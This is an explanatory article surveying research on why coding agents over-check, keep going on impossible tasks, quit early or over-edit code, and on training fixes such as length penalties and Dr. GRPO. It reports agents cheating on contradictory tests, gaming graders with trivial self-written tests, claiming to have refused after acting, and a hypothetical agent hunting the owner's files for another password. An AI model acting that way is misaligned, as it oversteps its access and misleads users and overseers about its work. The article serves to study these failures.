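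Repeating a test that has already passed looks much rarer. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found no such repeats in 94% of runs, although their tasks were small and mostly easy. They also had an LLM judge count redundant checks in the models' reasoning. Runs with three or more redundant checks cost 18 times as much as runs with none, yet succeeded no more often. The checks alone can't easily explain such a large gap, because those runs made only 2.5 times as many tool calls. Some of the gap may come from the harness. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as the other harness in the study, and about half of its tool calls were test runs, compared with 22% for the other harness.

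In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent repeatedly reviewed its own finished code, and 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no changes. The changes from the other reviews weren't necessarily improvements.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The best-tested explanation is that people prompt models to make checks that the models already make. Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, registered their hypotheses in advance and gave six open models the same 24 coding tasks with different instructions. Instructions to be unusually certain added a redundant re-check to the typical run on all six models, increased reasoning by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, and typically added about two tool calls after the tests had passed. They did not raise the success rate, but agents with the ordinary prompt already succeeded about 96% of the time, which left few errors to catch.

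*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on real software issues. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files often changed whether agents wrote them, but didn't significantly change how many issues the agents resolved. For three of the six models, the prompts substantially changed the number of calls or tokens used. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions that tell the model to verify its work.

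QwQ added 2 and 3 thirteen times without being asked to repeat the sum, so prompts can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is RLVR, which typically gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, whatever its length. This sets c to zero in the cost rule. In the earlier example, the second check raises the share of correct fixes by 1.6 percentage points, and a third would raise it by about 0.3. Both checks increase the average reward, even though neither gain is worth 2,000 tokens.

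The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Long and colleagues report that pretrained models reflect only occasionally, and that reinforcement learning makes them do it much more. But Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that nearly all the improvement came from better first answers, which became 4.6 and 7.7 points more accurate. Reflection after the first answer added only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Correcting wrong first answers therefore added little reward, though a small advantage may be enough to reinforce checking if nothing penalizes it. A flaw in GRPO that makes wrong answers longer may also contribute. Training the same model with and without a length penalty would test the explanation more directly.

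Models may also learn to re-check by imitating solutions that do it. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the longest solutions gave about 4 points more accuracy than training on the shortest, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. It also made the models write some 5,600 more tokens of re-checking per problem. A developer who chose training data by accuracy alone would pick the longest solutions, and the model would learn to re-check even though its re-checks hardly help.

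Some checking seems to depend on cues unrelated to the problem's difficulty. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model continue nearly finished reasoning, with or without extra text in the prompt. When the extra text was long, 46% of the continuations ended the reasoning, compared with 21% without it, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became rarer. The reasoning so far was the same in both cases, so the need for another check was presumably the same too.

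Of the possible explanations, human feedback has the least support. A rater who can't tell whether a program is correct may well prefer the reply that lists more checks. That would fit what Wang and colleagues suggest about length, but their work doesn't test needless checking. Raters also usually judge the reply and not the hidden reasoning, so their preferences would explain caveats and long lists of checks better than repeated work in the reasoning. Even for caveats the evidence is mixed, since InstructGPT learned to hedge but newer reward models score a confident tone higher.

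### The case for checking

On long tasks, small error rates add up. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, an agent completes them all without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs 80% of its errors, it finishes with no unrepaired errors 82% of the time. An early mistake also does more damage than it would on a short task, because more of the later work builds on it.

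A well-designed check can save effort. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tested a method that runs each reproduction of a bug twice, once with the proposed fix and once without it. If the bug disappears only when the fix is in place, the agent has good evidence that the fix works and can stop checking. The method used about half as many steps as a control that made eight attempts at each issue, and it resolved 52.8% of issues, compared with 46.8% for the control.

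*PhysCodeGym* (2026), which has agents write physical simulations, includes a case where checking improved the result. An agent simulating wine pouring into a glass noticed that too much liquid was building up. It adjusted the flow twice, reran the simulation after each change, and inspected the final frames. Another agent's simulation of the same scene stopped early. That agent changed some settings but never got a successful run afterwards, and its submission was missing frames.

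Models may also learn to check their work more selectively. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge whether their own solutions were right. The models became much more accurate at this and also solved problems better. The researchers think the models had begun to check mainly when they suspected an error.

Telling an agent to check less can backfire when the task is unclear. Weinberger and Hozez tried a prompt that encouraged agents to stop once they had a sufficient solution. On well-specified tasks, the prompt did not reduce diagnosis or final testing. On an ambiguous task, the agents didn't read a project file that spelled out the requirements, and three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt.

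## What makes an agent keep going, and how much of it comes from human feedback?

Human feedback is probably not the main reason agents keep going when they should stop, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The best before-and-after comparisons point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which makes models much less willing to admit that they can't answer. Those comparisons tested models on single questions, many of them in math, rather than on agent tasks. In real products, developers also tell agents to keep going, and the harness affects how readily the same model gives up.

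### Four possible causes

Suppose a coding agent can't test its fix because a shop's database rejects its password. It searches the owner's files for another password instead of reporting the problem and stopping.

It may do this because people prefer work that looks finished. A rater comparing "fixed and tested" with "fixed, but I couldn't run the test" may well pick the first, especially if they see only the final report and not the search for a password.

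Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could also make an agent keep going, even without human ratings. If the agent earns a reward only when a test passes, it scores no higher for stopping with good reason than for failing.

The agent may also be following instructions, since many prompts include an instruction not to stop until the problem is solved. Or the harness may keep the agent going, for example by restarting it whenever it tries to finish.

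These explanations make different predictions. If instructions are the cause, deleting the relevant ones from the prompt should make the agent stop sooner. If the harness is the cause, the same model should behave differently in a different harness. If training is the cause, the habit should grow during the stage responsible, either preference training or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

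The causes can also work together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, the company trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models. That training would make an instruction to keep going more effective.

### Why RLVR favors one more attempt

Let p be the chance that the agent will pass the check if it continues. Continuing earns p on average, and stopping earns 0. If a justified stop earned a points instead, the best policy would be to

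stop if p < a

Under ordinary RLVR, a is zero, so continuing has a higher expected reward than stopping, however small the chance of success. The shop owner might accept an hour's work for a 50% chance of a working test, but not for a 1% chance.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* supports this account of the incentive. In that 2026 study, models received a reward during RLVR for saying "I don't know", and the size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers.

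In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression, where a simple score gives the same number to behaviors that people would value very differently. Here an honest stop, a careless failure and a failure that damages the owner's files all score 0.

GRPO compares the scores of several attempts at the same task:

A_i = ( R_i − mean(R) ) / std(R)

R_i is the score of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage A more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task. One succeeds, six fail after a long effort, and one stops early and honestly explains why. The success has an advantage of about 2.65, while the early stop has the same advantage as the six failures, about −0.38.

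If the task is impossible, however, all eight attempts score 0, no attempt is better than average, and the model learns nothing from them. RLVR therefore can't directly teach an agent to persist with impossible tasks. The agent would have to carry the habit over from hard tasks on which persistence sometimes worked.

### The same models before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 math problems with automatically checked answers. They found that this training could cut the models' refusal rate on questions with no answer by more than 80%.

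In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the question gives the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the detail of where the numbers start. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows how often the models refused unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

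| Model | Math, standard training | Math, 10% unanswerable | Facts, standard training | Facts, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The three larger models could evidently learn to refuse, so the standard training had not rewarded them for it. All the training problems were in math, yet the habit spread to factual questions. Habits would have to spread between tasks in this way if RLVR makes agents persist with impossible work. Teaching the models to refuse did lower their accuracy on answerable problems, by at most 5 percentage points on four sets and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth, which had only 40 problems.

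Shi and colleagues did not compare RLVR with preference training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closer by testing Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The test questions included some with false premises, some with no known answer, and some that left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it.

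On most kinds of question, models abstained more often after supervised training and DPO, then less often after RLVR. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply during supervised training. The researchers suspect the training data contained few such questions.

This is the closest to a direct test of preference training, which mostly seems to have helped. But the improvement may be partly superficial, because the LLM judge counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstaining. A model that had only learned to hedge, as InstructGPT did, would therefore score better. Tülu 3's preference labels also came largely from a language model, so the DPO stage doesn't show what the model would have learned from human raters.

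Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. This is weaker evidence about RLVR, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning. Both often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

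### How GRPO makes long failures cheap

Some of the extra length in RLVR comes from the algorithm and not from the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to a division in GRPO's objective, which in simplified form is

(1/G) · Σ_i (1/|o_i|) · Σ_t ρ_{i,t} · A_i

G is the number of attempts, |o_i| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t in attempt i under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the attempt.

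The factor 1/|o_i| divides each attempt's reward or penalty by its number of tokens. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but 0.001 for one of 1,000, so each token of the longer answer is discouraged only a tenth as much. Among right answers, the same division favors short ones.

In the example with eight attempts, suppose the honest stop took 100 tokens and each failure took 1,000. Training would then penalize each token of the honest stop ten times as heavily as each token of a failure. This follows from the formula, but the researchers tested only math problems, not agents that stop honestly.

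Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate bias toward very easy and very hard tasks. When four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1, compared with 2.65 when only one succeeds. Without this division, the advantages would be 0.5 and 0.875. GRPO thus gives extra weight to successes on tasks the model rarely solves.

The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. A developer can divide by a constant instead, such as the maximum length allowed. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version. Answers grew longer under both as the model improved, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, without reducing reasoning performance.

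The flaw can affect RLHF as well as RLVR. The same researchers checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, and all five divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. A developer who used one of them for RLHF could have made the model's worse answers longer even if raters didn't prefer longer answers.

Some training in 2026 still appears to have the flaw. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, uses standard GRPO to train models to decline unanswerable questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, presents Dr. GRPO as a fix for developers who notice answers getting longer but not more accurate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, lists seven more methods that don't divide by length.

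One of the seven is a 2025 method from Moonshot's Kimi team. If Moonshot also used it for Kimi K3, the flaw can't explain that model's excessive proactiveness. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish this part of their training, so outsiders can't tell whether the flaw affects their agents.

### Do agents know when to stop?

Agents are worse at stopping than at completing tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one but decline or ask a question in the other. In one pair, the changed task includes a document whose label gives 2024 as the approved version, while the official registry lists 2025. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks on which they should have acted and 59.1% of those on which they should not have.

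In about 18% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that it had held back. These runs made up nearly half of the failures to decline, but they were not cases of persistence. In about 20% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent went ahead and delivered a wrong result, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refused. Some agents canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

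In 74% of the cases where a problem emerged partway through a task and the agent failed to stop, a tool's output had already shown it the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can likewise recognize that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. RLVR could make a model continue in these cases, but so could an instruction to finish the task.

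The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Models got both halves of a pair right 67% of the time when a tool was missing, but only 28% when the evidence conflicted, so they don't seem to have a general tendency to continue whatever the problem. An agent can still write a finished-looking briefing from conflicting documents, but it can't make a payment without a payment tool.

Model families also changed in different directions. Newer Claude models were 13 percentage points better at declining than older ones, and newer Gemini models were 22 points better, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks but declined less reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should decline (79.0%) than when it should act (76.5%). All these developers use reinforcement learning, so the method evidently doesn't make persistence inevitable.

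*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so a model that keeps trying to pass can succeed only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally did so more. More training on passing tests could explain the difference, but stronger models differ in many other ways, and they may simply be better at finding tricks.

### What the harness adds

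Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful attempt had used, such as the payment tool for a task that involves paying. They told each model to judge first whether the task was possible, and to stop if it wasn't. The nine models wrongly continued between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the time. Splitting one agent into two can make it much better at recognizing impossible tasks.

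When one agent planned the work and another carried it out, the average rate of wrongly continuing fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. The comparison may cover only one model, because 54.6% is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, while all nine models average about 49%. Even so, rearranging the software around a model had a large effect. A planner may do better because it has to match each step to a tool before the work begins.

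Cheng and colleagues also found that turning on reasoning mode helped models stop, which seems to conflict with AbstentionBench's results. But Cheng's prompt asked models to decide whether the task was feasible before they started work, so they had a clear opportunity to reason about stopping.

The harness doesn't fully explain why agents keep going. In AgentAbstain, closed models correctly declined 62.4% of the time and open-weight models 53.1%, but the two groups ran in different harnesses. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues swapped the harnesses of four models, a gap between the groups remained. The harness can still make an agent much more or less likely to keep going, just as it had a large effect on how often the same model took overeager actions.

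### Instructions to keep going

OpenAI has recommended persistence instructions for several generations of models. Its GPT-4.1 guide advises developers to tell agents to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to stop only when they are sure the problem is solved. OpenAI got its best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, using a prompt with an even stronger instruction: "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem".

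OpenAI reports that this kind of persistence reminder, combined with two others about using tools and planning, raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. OpenAI doesn't say whether that means percentage points or a fifth of the original score. Planning accounted for 4% in a separate test, but OpenAI published no result for the persistence instruction alone, so we don't know how much of the gain came from it.

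OpenAI added the instruction to keep the model from handing control back too early, and described the three reminders as turning a "chatbot-like" model into a more "eager" agent. If human feedback had already made models persistent, they would hardly have needed this instruction. This suggests that training on single replies teaches a model to answer and stop, at least when most of its training is in chat.

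OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 has a stronger version: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, continue, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards. This instruction makes it hard for the agent with the rejected password to do the right thing. But the guide also advises developers to define when an agent may hand back control, and to have it ask more readily before a deletion or a payment than before a search.

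OpenAI presents the text as an option for developers who want more autonomy, and it may suit tasks where every change is easy to undo. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that GPT-5 sometimes interrupted long tasks to ask for clarification, so its prompt told the model to make changes without asking, because users could reject them afterwards. Another of Cursor's prompts urged models to be thorough. This had kept older models from stopping too early, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks.

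In a later troubleshooting guide, OpenAI lists overthinking, laziness and excessive deference as problems with GPT-5, and recommends the persistence prompt to reduce deference. The guide gives no measurements. Persistence is also the first advice in OpenAI's guide for developers moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Developers who copied these prompts may have caused some of the behavior that users now attribute to RLHF.

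### Agents that stop too early

Any explanation of persistence also has to account for agents that quit before the work is done. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu, 2026) describes agents that reason about which tests an evaluator will probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task finished once those pass, leaving unusual cases untested and the real requirement unmet. Fu observed this while training and evaluating large coding agents but gives no figures for how often it happened.

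Fu cites an example from research at Google DeepMind, in which an agent learned to write its own test before writing the code. The test checked only whether the function returned an empty list when given an empty list. The agent then wrote a function that always returned an empty list, which passed.

According to Fu, the agent behaves this way because it guesses what the grader will check and does just enough to pass. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or an LLM judge. This behavior differs from ordinary cheating because the agent doesn't tamper with the tests.

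The same motive could make an agent go on too long, if it continues whenever it expects another step to raise its chance of satisfying the grader. If such an agent in the shop thinks the grader will run only one test, it stops once that test passes, without checking whether the fix works in February. If it can't run the test because the password was rejected, it expects no reward for stopping but might get some by continuing, so it looks for a different password. The owner would have wanted more work in the first case and less in the second.

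The best evidence that models follow a grader in this way comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of a model from different points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents about what graders like. One copy learned that the grader preferred a compact style of loop in code and the developer preferred the ordinary style, and the other learned the reverse. The measure was

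grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The gap tended to rise between the early and late versions. It stayed small when the invented documents set the developer against the user, with no grader involved.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a situation much like the rejected password. The documents described tasks that a rule made impossible, and stated either that graders reward secretly breaking the rule or that they reward admitting failure. In one test, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's. So reinforcement learning can make an agent's willingness to admit failure depend on whether it thinks the grader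 approves.

That makes a single cause plausible, but the study didn't measure early stopping. The explanation is also too flexible, because almost any stopping point would please some possible grader. To test it, researchers would need to change a model's beliefs about how thorough the grader is and see whether it stops at a different point. Fu also reports that better examples in supervised training reduce early stopping considerably, so some agents may have learned to stop early from examples that ended too soon.

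Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't single out human feedback as the cause. The o3 run was aimed at capabilities, and an agent can learn to satisfy an automatic test as easily as a person.

### How to isolate human feedback

A direct test would start with one model that has had supervised training on agent tasks. Researchers would leave one copy unchanged, train a second on people's comparisons of complete agent runs, and train a third with RLVR on the same tasks, using the same algorithm and amount of training as for the second. They would then run all three in the same harness, with and without an instruction to keep going.

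The test tasks should come in pairs like those in AgentAbstain, one possible and one impossible. Researchers would count how many steps each agent takes after the obstacle becomes visible, and how often it gives up on the possible version. Without the second count, an agent that always quit at once would get a perfect score.

Researchers would also split the raters into two groups to test the effect of preferring finished-looking work. One group would read only the final reports, and the other would see everything the agent did. If the agent trained on the first group's choices went on longer after hitting an obstacle than the agent trained on the second's, or more often presented unfinished work as complete, the raters' preference for a finished look would be a cause. If both agents stopped about as readily as the untouched copy and only the RLVR agent kept going, human feedback would contribute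 little to the persistence.

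## Can changes to training remove these habits?

In experiments on small models, changes to training have removed much of the verbosity and most of the over-editing. Training can also teach a model to ask about vague requests, as DialogGRPO did, and to decline impossible problems, as the experiments with unanswerable math questions did. These results come from chats and single questions, but there is far less evidence about agents that do more than they were asked or don't stop when they should.

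Developers can try to reduce verbosity by changing the preference data, the reward model or the training objective. Singhal and colleagues tried simple changes like these, with mixed results. Later methods are meant to remove the reward for length but keep the reward for useful detail.

### Pairs that separate length from content

Length and content usually go together in preference data, so Kim and colleagues built new pairs in which only one varies. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites added or cut filler without changing the meaning, while others kept the length but lost detail or accuracy.

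Researchers took pairs of answers in which a reward model scored a wordy answer, A, above a concise one, B. They then shortened A to B's length in different ways without changing its meaning. If the model scored B above a shortened version, A had been ahead only because of its length. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of the shortened versions reversed the ranking. The researchers then retrained the model to prefer B to the shortened versions of A, and to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content.

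A three-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO against the new reward model gave answers 45% shorter than one trained against the old reward model. Its win rate against Llama 2 was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for the other policy. After a correction for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%.

The reward model was still poor after retraining. On pairs where people had voted for a much shorter answer, its choice matched theirs 24.9% of the time before retraining and 49.3% afterwards, which is about chance. On RewardBench, a general test where guessing scores 50%, its score rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. The method therefore seems to have removed the preference for longer answers without making the model much better at judging quality. This may be partly because a reward model, not people, labelled the new pairs by ranking answers of equal length.

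### Taking length out of the score

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_q) and one for length (r_l). Besides predicting people's choices, training minimizes

|ρ(r_q, L)| − ρ(r_l, L)

where L is the length of the answer and ρ is the correlation. This pushes everything related to length into r_l. The developer then discards r_l and trains the policy on r_q alone.

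Discarding it also loses the cases where people had good reason to want a longer answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep both outputs and let the question decide how much length should count:

r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + w(x) · r_l(x, y)

The weight w(x) comes from a third output that depends only on the prompt. It can be high for a request for an explanation and low for a narrow factual question. The researchers compared this method, ALBM, with others on the WebGPT data. They classified pairs as length-sensitive or length-neutral by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

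| Reward model | Accuracy | Score–length correlation | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

ALBM almost eliminated the correlation with length and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary reward model. A policy trained against ALBM wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for one trained against the ordinary reward model and 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time; the rest were ties. Bu and colleagues caution that they tested few datasets and that exploitation of length doesn't appear with every model and dataset.

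A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract the curve:

r_calibrated(x, y) = r(x, y) − r̂(|y|)

Here |y| is the answer's length and r̂(|y|) is roughly the average score of answers about that long. Suppose answers of 300 words average 1.8 and answers of 100 words average 1.2. A 300-word answer that scores 2.0 is 0.2 above the average for its length, while a 100-word answer that scores 1.6 is 0.4 above, so the shorter answer ranks higher after the adjustment.

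Calibration raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. With one reward model, Llama 3 8B's answers averaged 1,867 characters when the scores were calibrated and 2,404 when they were not. Its length-corrected win rate was 51.4% with calibration and 41.8% without. Its answers had averaged 1,967 characters before DPO, so calibration prevented them from growing. Gemma 2 9B's answers still grew with calibration, from 1,521 characters to about 1,800.

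The method assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average. Where long answers are better, it subtracts credit they deserve. Fein and colleagues also object that the curve pools answers to all prompts, so subtracting it may not remove the bias among answers to the same prompt, which is the bias that affects a policy.

Their alternative works inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same math questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove that component:

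h′ = h − (p · h) p

In a test of the correction, five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to everyday requests. The average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The chosen answers' length-corrected win rate rose for four of the five models, and the correction beat calibration on both measures. On math, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction also helps when a reward model is biased against long answers. In the newer reward models that marked down correct math answers for being verbose, it reduced the penalty without making the models less accurate on concise answers.

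### A price on every word

The most direct approach is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward:

R′ = R − λ · L

λ is hard to choose. Suppose the shop owner asks why the monthly total was wrong and whether earlier reports are affected. One answer covers both points in 60 words, and another takes 300. A third explains the bug in 15 words but doesn't mention that every earlier month is wrong too.

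| Answer | Reward | With λ = 0.005 | With λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 60 words | 2.0 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| Padded, 300 words | 2.3 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| Incomplete, 15 words | 1.6 | 1.53 | 1.45 |

Without a length penalty, the padded answer scores highest. With λ at 0.005 the complete answer scores highest, as it should, but at 0.01 the incomplete one does. The complete answer scores highest only if λ is between about 0.0013 and 0.0089, and the range would differ for another question or reward model.

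Huang and colleagues applied the same length penalty, 0.001 per character, to many reward models. It raised their RewardBench scores by 2.2 points on average. But when they used the reward models to rank chatbots, the penalty made one reward model's ranking much worse and had almost no effect on another's, partly because reward models score on different scales.

DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract a penalty, but Park and colleagues found in 2024 that the length term can go into its formula. If the training objective charges α for each token, the algebra that leads to ordinary DPO gives

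P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] + α(|A| − |B|) )

When the preferred answer A is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so training moves the policy less toward A. It moves the policy further toward A when A is shorter. Choosing α raises the same problem as choosing λ.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, changes the reward implicit in DPO. In DPO, that reward is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can build up a large total from many tiny changes in probability. SimPO uses the average per token and drops the reference model:

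r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

SimPO bases its reward on the average log probability of an answer's tokens, so an answer can't gain reward merely by having more of them. But averaging doesn't change the preference data, so if raters mostly chose answers with long introductions and closing summaries, SimPO can still teach the model to write them.

### Penalties for long reasoning

For reasoning models, a developer can apply the penalty only to right answers:

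R = 1 − λ · L / L_max if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

L_max is the maximum length allowed. With λ = 0.2 and L_max = 20,000 tokens, every 2,000 tokens adds a penalty of 0.02. The agent described earlier gets 10% of its fixes wrong, and its 2,000-token test catches 80% of those errors. The first check raises the chance of a correct fix by 8 percentage points, or 0.08, which is much more than the penalty. A second check raises it by only 0.016, which is less than the penalty, so the expected reward is highest when the policy stops after one check.

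Applying the length penalty only to correct answers matters on hard problems. Suppose a problem takes 8,000 tokens of work, which carries a penalty of 0.08, and the model has a 5% chance of solving it. If the penalty applied to wrong answers too, the average reward for trying would be 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the model would do better to give up at once for a reward of 0. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, the average reward for trying is 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046, which is better than giving up.

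For the same reason, this kind of penalty can't fix excessive persistence. An agent with almost no chance of success still gains by continuing, because a long failure is penalized no more than a short one. Fixing this would require rewarding the agent for stopping when stopping is justified, as in the experiments with unanswerable questions.

GRPO adds a complication, which *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes for code repair. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, their scores differ only in the length penalty, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges those differences however small λ is. If one attempt is half as long as the other seven, which are all equally long, it gets an advantage of 2.65 whether λ is 0.01 or 0.5. A single success among seven failures would get the same advantage.

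The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on problems the model always solves. That may be useful, since QwQ repeated itself most on easy problems. But a developer who picks a small λ as a precaution may shorten responses much more than intended. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, avoids this.

### Teaching a model to leave code alone

The fullest study of over-editing is *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026). The researchers took 400 short Python problems with known solutions and used a program to break each solution in one or two small ways, such as changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a range by one. They kept only the versions that failed the problems' tests. Because they knew what had changed, they also knew the smallest repair, which was a single token in half the problems.

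They measured the excess in each repair that passed the tests:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted function, M is the model's repair and G is the original solution. The distance d between two versions is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If restoring the original solution changes 1 token in 100 and the model changes 30, the excess is 0.29.

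In one problem with an off-by-one error, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code for missing values. The one-line fix passed the same five tests.

The researchers ran the test first with a plain request to fix the function, then with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. The table shows results for five of the models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible.

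| Model | Tests passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Tests passed, with clause | Excess, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. So the models could make smaller repairs, and their large repairs weren't improving correctness.

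A repair with a large excess can still be valid. One person reviewed 100 such repairs and found that about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes, while the rest contained unnecessary edits. Among the most heavily over-edited repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 35% changed what the function returned or did. In one of these, GPT-5.5 changed the code to write measurements as a single JSON array instead of one record per line. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line could break.

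Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to make smaller edits, using about 4,100 corrupted programs. Supervised fine-tuning imitated the exact minimal repairs. A variant imitated the smallest of the model's own successful repairs. DPO preferred the smallest successful repair to the largest. Reinforcement learning used the reward

R = 0.1 − E if the tests pass, and −0.2 if they fail

They tested the resulting models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also tested the models on general coding, using a separate test on which the original model scored 32.6%.

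| Training method | Tests passed, familiar bugs | Tests passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, exact repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

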